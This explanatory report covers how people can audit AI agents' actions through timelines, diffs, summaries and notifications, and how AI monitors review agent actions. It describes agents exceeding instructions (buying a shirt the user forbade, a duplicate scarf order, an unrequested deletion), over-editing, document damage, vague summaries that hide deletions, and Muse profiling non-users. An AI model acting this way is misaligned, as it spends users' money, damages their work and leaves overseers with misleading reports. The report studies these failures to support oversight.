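Sorting the timeline by consequence would put the second scarf order at the top, because Ana has only until 2 pm to cancel it. The drawback is that software has to judge the consequences, and if it ranked actions by type, it would put the document edit near the bottom.

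Grouping by task is probably the best default for routine review, because it places the request beside the results. Someone looking for a particular action usually starts from a date or an unfamiliar charge, so grouping by time or account will help them more. The software can offer all four groupings from the same stored records. An experiment with real users might show that a different default works better.

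### Why no company has the whole timeline

The Stuff article describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The provider never shared the instruction, and the retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user might have approved weeks earlier.

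Ana's agent company has the most complete record, since it has her instructions and the agent's log. It doesn't automatically see her bank payments, the card the shop saved, or the packing list. Ana could give it access to these, but then the company would be compiling the evidence of its own agent's mistakes and would also have her bank records. Software on Ana's phone would avoid both problems if the services let it collect their records.

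Standards would make it easier to join records from different accounts, but the main US effort starts with agent identity and authorisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the log, and how to connect each action to a person's authorisation. Their proposed project would also link actions to the agent's own identity and track where its instructions and data came from.

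The project would focus on agents inside organisations, "where greater control and visibility can be maintained". One suggested example is an agent that manages staff calendars. An employer usually controls both the agent and the calendar, so it can make them store the same identifier. Nobody has the same control over Ana's dentist, shop and bank. The first phase would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, but Booth and colleagues suggest that later phases could cover agents that face the public or work for individuals.

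The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which describes a conference session in November, when the project was still being planned. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback as it arrives, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

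The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, is meant more directly for people like Ana. It covers agents that act for a user under limited and revocable authority, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for these records. But the Stuff article points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence between companies. Google's AP2 already provides part of that chain for payments by recording the limits the user approved, but it doesn't specify how long each company must keep its part.

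### Who else could read it

Ana's bank can see that she paid a dentist, and her email service can see what she told her mother. Anyone who reads the combined timeline can see both, along with the gift and the dates her home will be empty.

Theft is the most obvious danger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, reported in August that ChatGPT's Computer History logged clicks, keystrokes and app switches and turned them into a searchable memory. The feature stored the memory files on the user's Mac as unencrypted plain text, so any program running under the same user account could read them, including malware like the kind that could take over Muse on a Mac.

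OpenAI limited the feature in other ways. It took no screenshots, recorded no sound and left out private browsing, and users could pause it or exclude particular apps. The computer deleted the temporary event files after 48 hours. These limits reduced what a thief could find, but they didn't protect the memory files that remained. The feature was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

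The agent's provider may also be able to read the timeline. In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Booth, 2026), an investigation for TIME, reported that Muse's internal instructions had it map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse, and share anonymised insights across its system. Ana's mother and the friends on the trip would also appear in Ana's timeline without having agreed to it. The task reference adds a smaller risk, because even a random number lets companies link a person's activity. The Stuff article therefore recommends making the reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

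Courts can order people and companies to hand over relevant records, so a timeline that Ana kept for a refund could end up in a divorce case. Someone at home may be able to read it just by opening her unlocked laptop. That might spoil the surprise of Ana's scarf, but it could endanger a person planning to leave a violent partner if the timeline showed a call to a lawyer and a new bank account. A separate passcode would help, as would a way to keep chosen errands off the shared screen.

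### A different view for each reader

The separate views that Shi and DiFranzo recommend are partly a response to this problem, since the full record may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. For the edit of the travel document, the views might look like this:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Ana | What the agent changed, and whether she can restore it |
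| Developer at the agent's maker | The sequence of tool calls, any errors, and the state of the page |
| Auditor | The permission the agent had, the version of the policy that allowed the edit, and any approval |
| Friend who shares the document | That an agent made the edit, on whose authority, which company is responsible, and how to ask for a correction |

If the friend complained that the bus time was missing, Ana and the developer could use the shared action identifier to find the right edit without the friend seeing anything about the dentist.

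The developer's view reveals the most, since the page state could include the whole document. The company could mask the text until Ana reports a problem and agrees to show it. It could also show her everyone who opens her record, as the Nordic health services do for patients.

Separate views control what each reader sees through the company's software. They give no protection against a thief who copies the stored record underneath.

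### Deletion or evidence

The longer Ana keeps her timeline, the more a thief or a court could learn from it. If she deletes it after a week, she may have nothing to show the shop when she notices the second charge on her bank statement.

One compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. Screenshots and full page contents are the most intrusive, so a company could delete them after a few weeks. Receipts are short, so Ana could keep them for as long as she might seek a refund or make a claim. If she opens a dispute, the software should keep everything connected with it until the dispute ends.

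The software also has to choose between copying a record and linking to it. If the timeline contains a copy of the email to Ana's mother, the text stays there after Ana deletes the email, which may not be what she intended. If it contains only a link, deleting the email also removes the evidence of what it said. Links are better for most private messages, with a copy when Ana asks for one. The shop and the bank will still have their own records, whatever she deletes from the timeline.

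Ana could use data-protection law to get records from a company that offers no download button. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. UK law gives people a similar right. A request is far too slow to stop a parcel that leaves at 2 pm, and Ana will receive only what the company still has. The company may also have to withhold details about other people, such as her friends' edits to the document.

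The same law lets people ask companies to erase their data, except data the company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. An agent company could therefore have grounds to keep the record of a disputed order after a request to delete it, but it would have a much weaker case for keeping every email the agent had read.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has its own rules on logs, but they cover only systems that the act classifies as high-risk. The high-risk systems under Annex III are those used in sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Those under Annex I are connected with products that EU safety law already regulates.

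*Article 12* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) and *Article 26* (European Commission) set the rules for keeping those logs.

| Article | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of their high-risk systems | Automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use |
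| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, meaning those who use the system professionally | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and both articles mention data-protection law in particular.

None of these duties has started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start for the Annex III group from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set the start for the Annex I group at 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

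An agent that moves dental appointments and buys scarves would probably not count as high-risk. Even if Ana used a high-risk system, she would have no duty to keep logs as long as her use was private. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that deployers' obligations don't apply to people using AI systems in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The provider would still have its duties, but none of the three articles gives a private user the right to read the logs, so Ana would have to rely on data-protection law for access.

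The logs may also lack information Ana needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors does not satisfy Article 12 when people and a high-risk system share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion about who had delegated what, or who was supposed to check it. A log of Ana's morning with the same gap could list both scarf orders correctly but omit that she had asked for only one.

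## How can a person see what an agent changed in a document?

Ana's timeline records that her agent edited the travel document, but not that the edit removed the bus time. To see what changed, she needs a diff, which compares the text before and after the edit. Software can produce one without relying on the model's account of its work. But one important change can be hard to spot in a diff with dozens of trivial ones, and people often approve edits without reading them closely.

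### How software computes a diff

Suppose the itinerary in Ana's document had four lines before the edit and four lines after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight: Friday 9.40 am | Flight: Friday 9.40 am |
| 2 | Airport bus: Friday 7.15 am | Hotel: Casa Azul |
| 3 | Hotel: Casa Azul | Address: 12 Example Street |
| 4 | Dinner: Friday 8 pm | Dinner: Friday 8 pm |

A program that compared the lines by number would report that lines 2 and 3 had both changed, although the hotel line only moved up. Diff programs instead look for the *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Here the LCS is flight, hotel, dinner. It can't have four lines because the bus line is missing from the new version.

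A program can find the LCS by filling in a table. Each cell holds the length of the LCS for the old lines down to that row and the new lines across to that column. If the row's line and the column's line match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. If they differ, the cell takes the larger of the values above it and to its left.

| Old ↓ / New → | (none) | Flight | Hotel | Address | Dinner |
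|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dinner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The program then works back from the bottom right. Dinner matches dinner, so it keeps that line and moves diagonally. Hotel doesn't match address, and the larger neighbour is on the left, so the program marks the address as added. Hotel then matches hotel. Bus doesn't match flight, and the larger neighbour is above, so the program marks the bus as removed. Flight matches flight, which leaves this diff:

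```
  Flight: Friday 9.40 am
- Airport bus: Friday 7.15 am
  Hotel: Casa Azul
+ Address: 12 Example Street
  Dinner: Friday 8 pm
```

The number of changes is the total number of lines in both versions minus twice the length of their longest common subsequence, or 8 − 6 = 2.

For two versions of 1,000 lines each, the table would have about a million cells. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes the usual faster method. Its running time grows with N × D, where N is the total number of lines in both versions and D is the number of changes. With 2,000 lines and two changes, that is on the order of 4,000 steps. The advantage disappears when the versions have little in common.

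The software should also compare a copy saved immediately before the agent's edit with one saved immediately after. Ana added a packing list from her phone at 8.05, and the agent made its edit at 8.18. If the software compared last night's version with the current one, Ana's list would look like the agent's work.

### Where a diff misleads

Because a longest common subsequence keeps lines in order, it can't represent a move. If the agent moves a paragraph, the diff shows a removal in one place and an addition in another. A reader who recognises the text may assume the two copies are identical and miss a price the agent changed while moving it. Some programs detect moved blocks, but they still need to mark any differences inside them.

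Reformatting can make a comparison mark too many changes or too few. If the agent changes all the times in the itinerary to the 24-hour format, such as "8 pm" to "20.00", almost every line will be marked. But if one of Ana's friends had struck through the dinner because the restaurant cancelled, and the agent removed the strikethrough, a plain-text comparison would show no change, even though the dinner would seem to be on again.

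If an agent rewrites the whole document, the two versions may have no lines in common. The diff then shows the old document followed by the new one, and Ana has to compare them herself.

Models often rewrite more than they need to, at least in code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a bug that a programmer could fix by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and its version passed the same tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average amount of unnecessary change by about a third and slightly increased the share of bugs they fixed. The study covered only short Python functions, but an agent's maker could try a similar standing instruction for documents.

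A small change to a number can be the hardest to spot. If the agent changes the time of Ana's bus from 7.15 to 7.45 while correcting thirty spellings, the new time is one of thirty-one marked changes. The amount of colour on the page shows how much text changed but not which changes matter, so Ana could overlook the new time and miss her bus.

### Comparing lines, words or meaning

Suppose the agent changes "Airport bus: Friday 7.15 am" to "Airport bus: leaves Friday at 7.45 am".

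| Comparison | What Ana sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By line | The whole old line removed and the whole new line added | She has to find the difference within the line |
| By word | "7.15" removed; "leaves", "at" and "7.45" added | Harmless words get the same marks as the time |
| By meaning | Bus departure: 7.15 am → 7.45 am | It covers only details the software recognises |

To compare two versions of a document by meaning, software first turns each into structured data. For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built software that splits each version of a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips before comparing them. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the similarity score. Changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it sharply, even though only one digit is different.

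Each of 52 types of document needed its own comparison software. General-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4's judgements, agreed only moderately with the scores from this specialised software. Ana's travel document has no fixed format, so software for it might recognise flights and hotels but not buses. A comparison by meaning would then leave out the deleted line. Showing that comparison above an ordinary word diff is safer than replacing the word diff with it.

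### Spreadsheets, calendars, settings and photos

A spreadsheet can look right even after an agent has damaged it. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested agents on 170 tasks that required editing office files without disturbing the rest of their contents. In one case, the agent's operator reported that the agent had replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number, which was correct that day but would not update when the data changed. On the 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made every requested edit correctly but failed eight tasks because a hidden sheet had become visible. Anyone who hides private figures before sharing a spreadsheet would want a diff to show that change.

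*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint table that looked updated even though the agent had not correctly changed the underlying table. A diff of an office file therefore has to compare the file's structure as well as its appearance.

Other things that agents change have no lines of text to compare, but the software can still show their state before and after.

| Changed item | What a useful diff shows | What is easy to miss |
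|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Old and new value and formula of each changed cell; sheets added, removed, hidden or revealed | A formula replaced by its current result |
| Calendar event | Old and new time, place, guests and repeat pattern | A change to every weekly meeting instead of one |
| Settings page | Name of each changed setting, with its old and new value | A second setting that changed with the first |
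| Deleted photo | Small copy of the photo, its date and album, and the deadline for restoring it | Whether another copy exists |

A file name such as "IMG_2041" would tell Ana very little about the photo, so the record needs to include a small copy of it. But if she asked the agent to delete the photo because it was private, she won't want the log to keep that copy. The software could delete it once the original can no longer be recovered.

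### Accepting edits or restoring a version

Word processors let people deal with unwanted edits in two ways. With *tracked changes*, the program marks each insertion and deletion, and the reader can accept or reject each one. With *version history*, the program stores earlier versions of the whole document, and the reader can restore one.

Tracked changes would let Ana accept the hotel's address and reject the deletion of the bus time. But she would have to decide on every edit, even if thirty of them were spelling corrections. Her friends might also have to read a marked-up itinerary until she finished.

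With version history, Ana does not have to do anything when the agent makes an edit, which suits someone who is at work, but she has more to do later. She has to realise that something is missing, find the right version and consider what has changed in the document since. If a friend added a restaurant at noon, restoring the version from before the agent's edit would remove the restaurant. To recover one lost line, it is better to copy it into the current version, and a "restore" button beside each deletion in the diff could do that for her.

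An agent's maker could offer tracked changes for a contract or letter that Ana intends to read before anyone else sees it, and version history for a shared document that needs to stay up to date. Version history is still useful after Ana accepts a tracked change, because the program then removes the marks and the old text from the page.

### Do people review diffs well?

Programmers routinely review one another's changes as diffs, so most of the evidence comes from code. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 multi-file changes from 182 projects. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60 per cent.

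Other research also suggests that people review large changes less well. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes two studies that found reviews of smaller changes more effective. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), earlier research found that the share of useful comments falls as a change affects more files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers in the Chromium OS project were more likely to miss a security defect when a change affected more directories.

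But large changes may be harder in other ways, so these studies don't prove that splitting them up would help. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. Reviewers who received a change in smaller, coherent parts reported fewer false problems but didn't find more real defects. Rahman and colleagues found that the files least often involved in later bug fixes came from medium-sized changes of around ten files, not from the smallest ones. They suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Ana might have the same difficulty if a diff showed only the deleted line and not the itinerary around it.

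The order of changes in a diff also affects what reviewers notice. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 106 participants, in which reviewers were 64 per cent more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Review tools usually list files alphabetically. An agent's diff could begin with deletions and changed dates, times and prices, since a reader may not reach the end.

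*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of people checking a language model's edits to ordinary text. It introduced InkSync, an editor in which GPT-4 suggested changes. InkSync showed deleted and inserted words in colour, and users could accept or dismiss each suggestion or accept them all at once. Thirty-five people used it to adapt sales emails for a fictional travel agency, and the researchers made the model include factual errors in about half its suggestions.

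With InkSync's coloured edits alone, participants kept only 23.4 per cent of the wrong suggestions out of their emails. When InkSync also warned them about new information and offered searches to check it, they kept out 43.5 per cent. A separate check of the finished email, with the model's text highlighted, raised the share of errors that people kept out or caught to 73 per cent.

These participants could see exactly what the model wanted to change, but a diff doesn't show that a new sentence about Madagascar is false. Ana's task is easier because she only needs to know that the bus time was deleted. However, InkSync's final check would not have helped her, because it highlighted only text the model had added that was still in the document.

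The writing tool *TreeWriter* (2026) highlights changes and asks users to confirm each one. In a study of the tool, one participant said that the highlighting reduced the time and effort of editing, but many said that they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely.

Asking people to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each change may help them catch bad ones. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of their own writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only chose which suggestions to accept adopted 65 per cent of the flawed ones, compared with 41 per cent for students who had to write a justification for each decision. Both groups accepted good suggestions at about the same rate. Few people would write a justification for every change, but an agent could ask for one before it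 deletes a page of someone's notes.

### How often models damage documents

Whether diffs are worth checking depends partly on how often agents damage documents. Laban and colleagues' 2026 study of delegated editing gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so the researchers could count any difference in meaning as damage. Each run had ten pairs, or 20 edits, and no person checked the document between edits.

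| Model | Score after 2 edits (out of 100) | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

Four of the models scored slightly lower when they had tools for editing files and running code. Scores also fell more on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and at 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Ana's itinerary is short, and she asked for one simple addition, so her agent should do much better than these averages.

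Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers wrote after the study attracted attention, describes the work as a stress test. According to the notes, commercial products can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table. The study's versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart, and the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between them, so today's models would probably score higher again.

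More recent tests on office files still show many failures. In July, GPT-5.5 with Codex passed 67 per cent of 210 document tasks, the best result among the combinations of model and software that Jiang and colleagues tried. In Wu and Wu's September results, Codex with the newer gpt-6-sol passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks, 44 of the 70 medium ones and none of the 50 hard ones, which each required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document. The automatic checks were strict and may have rejected some acceptable files, so a score of zero doesn't mean all the work was useless.

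Laban and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the total damage to documents came from occasional large errors, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. Many other pairs caused almost no damage. Someone who checks an agent's diffs may therefore see many good ones in a row and stop checking before they reach a bad one.

The type of error is also changing. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest mostly kept it but made it wrong. Wrong content is harder to spot in a diff, because a wrong time looks like any other correction, while a deleted line has nothing in its place. For a document that an agent edits every week, the software could also offer a comparison with the version from a month ago, which would include any damage the user had approved by mistake.

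### Summaries written over a diff

A model can summarize a diff in a sentence that Ana could read in a few seconds, such as "Added the hotel's address and removed the airport bus time." For a long document, a summary could also reduce thirty spelling corrections to one phrase, so that a changed time is easier to see.

The same grouping can hide a mistake. "Added the hotel's address and tidied the itinerary" leaves out the change Ana needs to know about, though it sounds like a reasonable description of the edit. The model has to pick out the important changes, and its input may not show that her friends are relying on the bus. A summary based on the diff should still be more complete than a self-report, since the model is given every recorded change. But it can't mention anything the diff missed, such as a hidden sheet that became visible.

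None of the studies above tested such summaries, though InkSync provides some evidence that a model can label individual edits. GPT-4 marked whether each of its suggestions added new information, and Laban and colleagues agreed with 97.5 per cent of the labels in a sample of 200. Ana would need a label for information that an edit removed, which this test did not cover.

Ordinary software can check a summary for omissions if it numbers the edits and requires the model to link each phrase to the edits it describes. The software can then list any edit without a link, and quote all deleted text in full whatever the model wrote. For Ana's document, the result might be:

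| Edit to the travel document | |
|---|---|
| Summary by the model | Added the hotel's address (edit 2) |
| Not in the summary | Edit 1 removed "Airport bus: Friday 7.15 am" |
| Options | Restore this line; see the full diff |

A vague phrase could still pass this check. If the model linked "tidied the itinerary" to edit 1, the software would count the deletion as described, and Ana would notice the missing bus only from the quotation of the deleted line.

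## When should an agent send a notification about what it did?

A diff can show Ana that the airport bus has disappeared from her travel document, but she has no reason to open the diff before Friday, when she needs the bus. Her agent could have asked for approval before making the edit, notified her right after, or included the edit in a summary that evening. The earlier she hears about an action, the more harm she can prevent. But early messages interrupt her, and if nearly all of them are unimportant, she may stop reading them or switch them off.

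### Approval, notification and summary

An approval request holds an action until the user agrees to it, so it can prevent any mistake the user recognises in advance. But the work stops until the user answers. If Ana is in a meeting, another patient may take the dental appointment before she looks at her phone.

A request also describes only what the agent is about to do, so someone who approves every purchase still needs a record of what happened next. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the shop, the items, the total and the card before a Dot pays, and the user authorises the purchase with a check such as Face ID. Approval doesn't confirm the order, so OpenAI tells users to look for the shop's confirmation afterwards.

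A notification sent straight after an action also interrupts the user, but the agent can keep working. It comes too late to prevent the action, though the user may be able to reverse it or warn the people it affects. A summary interrupts the user least and shows related actions together. Ana would see both scarf orders in an evening summary, but the second scarf would already be on its way.

| | Cost to the user | What it can still prevent | Ana's second scarf order |
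|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request | An interruption, and the work waits for an answer | Any mistake the user can see in the request | She refuses it and pays nothing |
| Notification | An interruption | Lasting harm, if she can still undo the action | She cancels before the shop dispatches it at 2 pm |
| Evening summary | A few minutes' reading | Harm that takes longer than a day, and repeats of the mistake | She has to send the scarf back |

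### Matching the message to the undo deadline

The software can leave an action for the next summary if the user will still have time to undo it then, and send a notification if not. Suppose Ana receives summaries at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm. The agent placed the second order at 8.16 am, so the 9 am summary would leave her five hours to cancel it. If the agent had placed the order at 9.05 am, the next summary would have come an hour after dispatch, and the software should have notified her at once. The overdraft texts from UK banks worked for a similar reason, because they arrived while customers could still avoid the charge.

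Ana also needs time to see the message. In an experiment with emailed security alerts, *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2024) found that about two thirds of people read the alert immediately and most of the others within a few hours. If the shop dispatched at 4 pm, many people would read a 3 pm summary too late, so the software should send it several hours before dispatch.

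Some actions have no useful undo period. If the agent emails Ana's mother the wrong time, a notification afterward only lets Ana send a correction. For an important email, the agent could ask Ana first. Or the software could hold the message for a few minutes and tell Ana it is about to be sent, so she can stop it without the agent having to wait for an answer.

For other actions, the notification should arrive while undoing the action would still be useful, even if the user could undo it much later. Ana can restore the bus time for as long as the document service keeps the earlier version, which may be months, but it is no use to her after 7.15 on Friday morning. A summary on Tuesday evening would be early enough, provided it quoted the deleted line. The software may not be able to determine when the bus leaves, so it should include deleted text in the next summary however long the text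 remains restorable.

### How many alerts are worth reading

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a week and gets 2 of them wrong. Its maker adds software that checks each action and alerts the user when something looks amiss. The check catches 90 per cent of the wrong actions, but it also raises an alert for 5 per cent of the correct ones:

Wrong actions flagged = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

Correct actions flagged = 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

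Share of alerts worth reading = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9) = 0.15

The user gets about twelve alerts a week, and about ten of them are false alarms. The check is fairly accurate, but correct actions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on correct actions produces most of the alerts.

Alerting only on consequential actions removes many of the false alarms. If 40 of the 200 actions are consequential, the user is alerted to a mistake only if it is among those 40.

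| When the user gets a message | Messages a week | Wrong actions reported | Share worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| After every consequential action | 40 | 2, if both are consequential | 5% |
| When the check flags any action | 11.7 | 1.8 | 15% |
| When the check flags a consequential action, and both mistakes are consequential | 3.7 | 1.8 | 49% |
| The same rule, but only one mistake is in an action classed as consequential | 2.9 | 0.9 | 32% |

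In the best case, about half the alerts are worth reading, and the restriction doesn't cause the user to miss any mistakes. In the last row, alerts are still twice as likely to be worth reading as without the restriction, but the user hears about fewer than half of the mistakes. Ana could easily miss a mistake this way if the software classed the edit to her travel document as minor.

If the check stays the same, the share of alerts worth reading falls as the agent makes fewer mistakes. With only one mistake every five weeks, that share would be less than 2 per cent. To bring it back to 15 per cent, the maker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

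### When people switch the requests off

The numbers above are invented, but OpenAI has published comparable figures for approval requests from Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody.

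OpenAI had a separate AI agent review those 720 actions instead. It approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the reviewing agent judged correctly, a person answering all the requests would have had good reason to refuse about one in a hundred.

Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, and the proportions vary with the task. The reviewing agent may also have let through actions that a careful person would have stopped. Still, the figures help explain the paper's report that users became frustrated with the requests and switched to Full Access, a mode that removes all of them, including those about the seven risky actions.

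Programmers who run an agent all day see far more requests than Ana would. But she has less reason to put up with them, because she delegated the errands to save time.

### Delivering notifications in batches

One remedy is to deliver the same messages in batches. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them men with jobs. For two weeks, an app on their phones delivered all their notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. People could still open any app to look for messages whenever they liked.

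People who got their notifications in three batches a day reported less stress and more productivity than those whose notifications arrived as usual, each by a little over half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. Turning notifications off made people more anxious, apparently because they worried about missing something.

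People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more strongly than the comparison group that they were missing important ones. Fitz and colleagues did not measure whether they had missed any. An agent's maker would need to know that, because a user who feels calmer but learns at 3 pm that the agent bought a second scarf has still paid for it. The researchers also compared many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so chance may account for some of the differences. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, a study at a Dutch financial company, describes the earlier evidence on batching email as mixed.

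Fitz and colleagues held back all notifications regardless of importance, though they note that some matter more than others. An agent could send routine reports in two or three summaries a day and notify the user immediately when the deadline to undo an action falls before the next summary. This would also give users less reason to worry about missing something, although the experiment didn't test this combination.

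### Alerts that people read and didn't act on

With a login alert, as with an agent's notification, people learn that something has used their account and have to decide from a few details whether anything is wrong. Markert and colleagues recruited 229 people in the US for what looked like a study of spatial reasoning. Each person created an account on the study's website. Of these, 110 received an alert after logging in themselves. The other 119 received an unexpected alert, a week after they had last used the account, about a login from Chrome on Windows in California.

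Everyone in the first group correctly left their password alone. In the second group, only 26 people, or 22 per cent, changed theirs.

Few people in the study overlooked the alert. About 90 per cent of those who saw it read or skimmed it, and 79 per cent of the second group understood that it was about a new login. Most of the failures came later, when some people gave the alert little thought, some suspected it was fraudulent, and others didn't know what to do. Eleven claimed they had logged in themselves, although nobody had. Seven said the account wasn't worth protecting. People would probably take more care with a bank account or an agent that can spend their money.

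*Was this you* (2025), based on interviews with 20 people in the US, divides the response to such an alert into four steps: reading it, checking that it is genuine, working out what happened, and choosing a remedy. Ana could fail at any of them. She might not read a message headed "Update from your agent". She can see what happened and why the software is contacting her from the heading on her receipt, "Second order for the same item in two minutes". Only 21 per cent of the 72 real login alerts collected by Markert and colleagues gave this information.

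The user also needs a way to act, such as a button that cancels an order. Some participants were reasonably suspicious of links in emails, so the button is better placed in the agent's own app.

In an experiment by Markert and colleagues, only 9 per cent of participants wanted an alert for every login, while 66 per cent wanted one after suspicious activity. Fifteen per cent mentioned being tired of such messages. Each person received only one alert during the experiment, so their tiredness came from other services. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly someone would stop reading a dozen alerts a week from an agent.

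### Texts and permission requests from Dots

On 28 October, OpenAI began a test that lets Pro subscribers in the US exchange texts with their Dots through iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS. A Dot can also text on its own initiative with "updates that may be relevant". In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't define "relevant" or promise a text after a purchase or a deletion, so a user who gets no text can't assume that nothing went wrong.

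Linq, an outside company, carries the messages, so a text that included the whole receipt would give it details of Ana's purchases and appointments. A short text that sends her to the app for the rest would reveal less.

An unprompted message can be very useful. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes testing a Dot for several days before the September launch. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the Dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read. The warning told Shipper something new while there was still time to choose another flight.

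But Shipper also had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" and found the Dot too unreliable to recommend. Voorhees, who tested a Dot in launch week, had a better experience. It asked for access to each tool when a task first needed it, and the requests felt natural rather than annoying. Two early reviews aren't enough to show how often Dots ask for too much, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. Dropped messages would be a serious fault in an agent that relies on notifications, because a user who hears nothing can't tell whether a warning was lost or there was nothing to report.

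### Everything, or only the exceptions?

Some users will want a notification for every action. If an agent buys Ana two scarves, she is the best judge of whether she wanted both, and if it reports only exceptions, she won't hear about mistakes it treated as normal. The company that makes the agent also chooses what counts as an exception, and it has a reason to choose narrowly because each alert about a mistake makes its product look worse.

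One reason to report only exceptions is that someone who receives 200 messages a week to find 2 mistakes is unlikely to read them all carefully. Markert and colleagues also think it's unfair to expect users to judge whether a new login is legitimate when the service, which holds their full login history, can't tell. This argument applies less well to agents, because users know things about their own wishes that they never wrote down. It does apply to Ana's duplicate order, which the software could detect from its own log.

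The two sides differ less than they seem to, because a company can record every action and still send few notifications. Both still have to settle who chooses which actions trigger a notification. In current products, the maker, the user and the model each make part of that choice.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes how this works for approval requests from connected apps. Users choose among up to four settings:

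| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information, but not change it |
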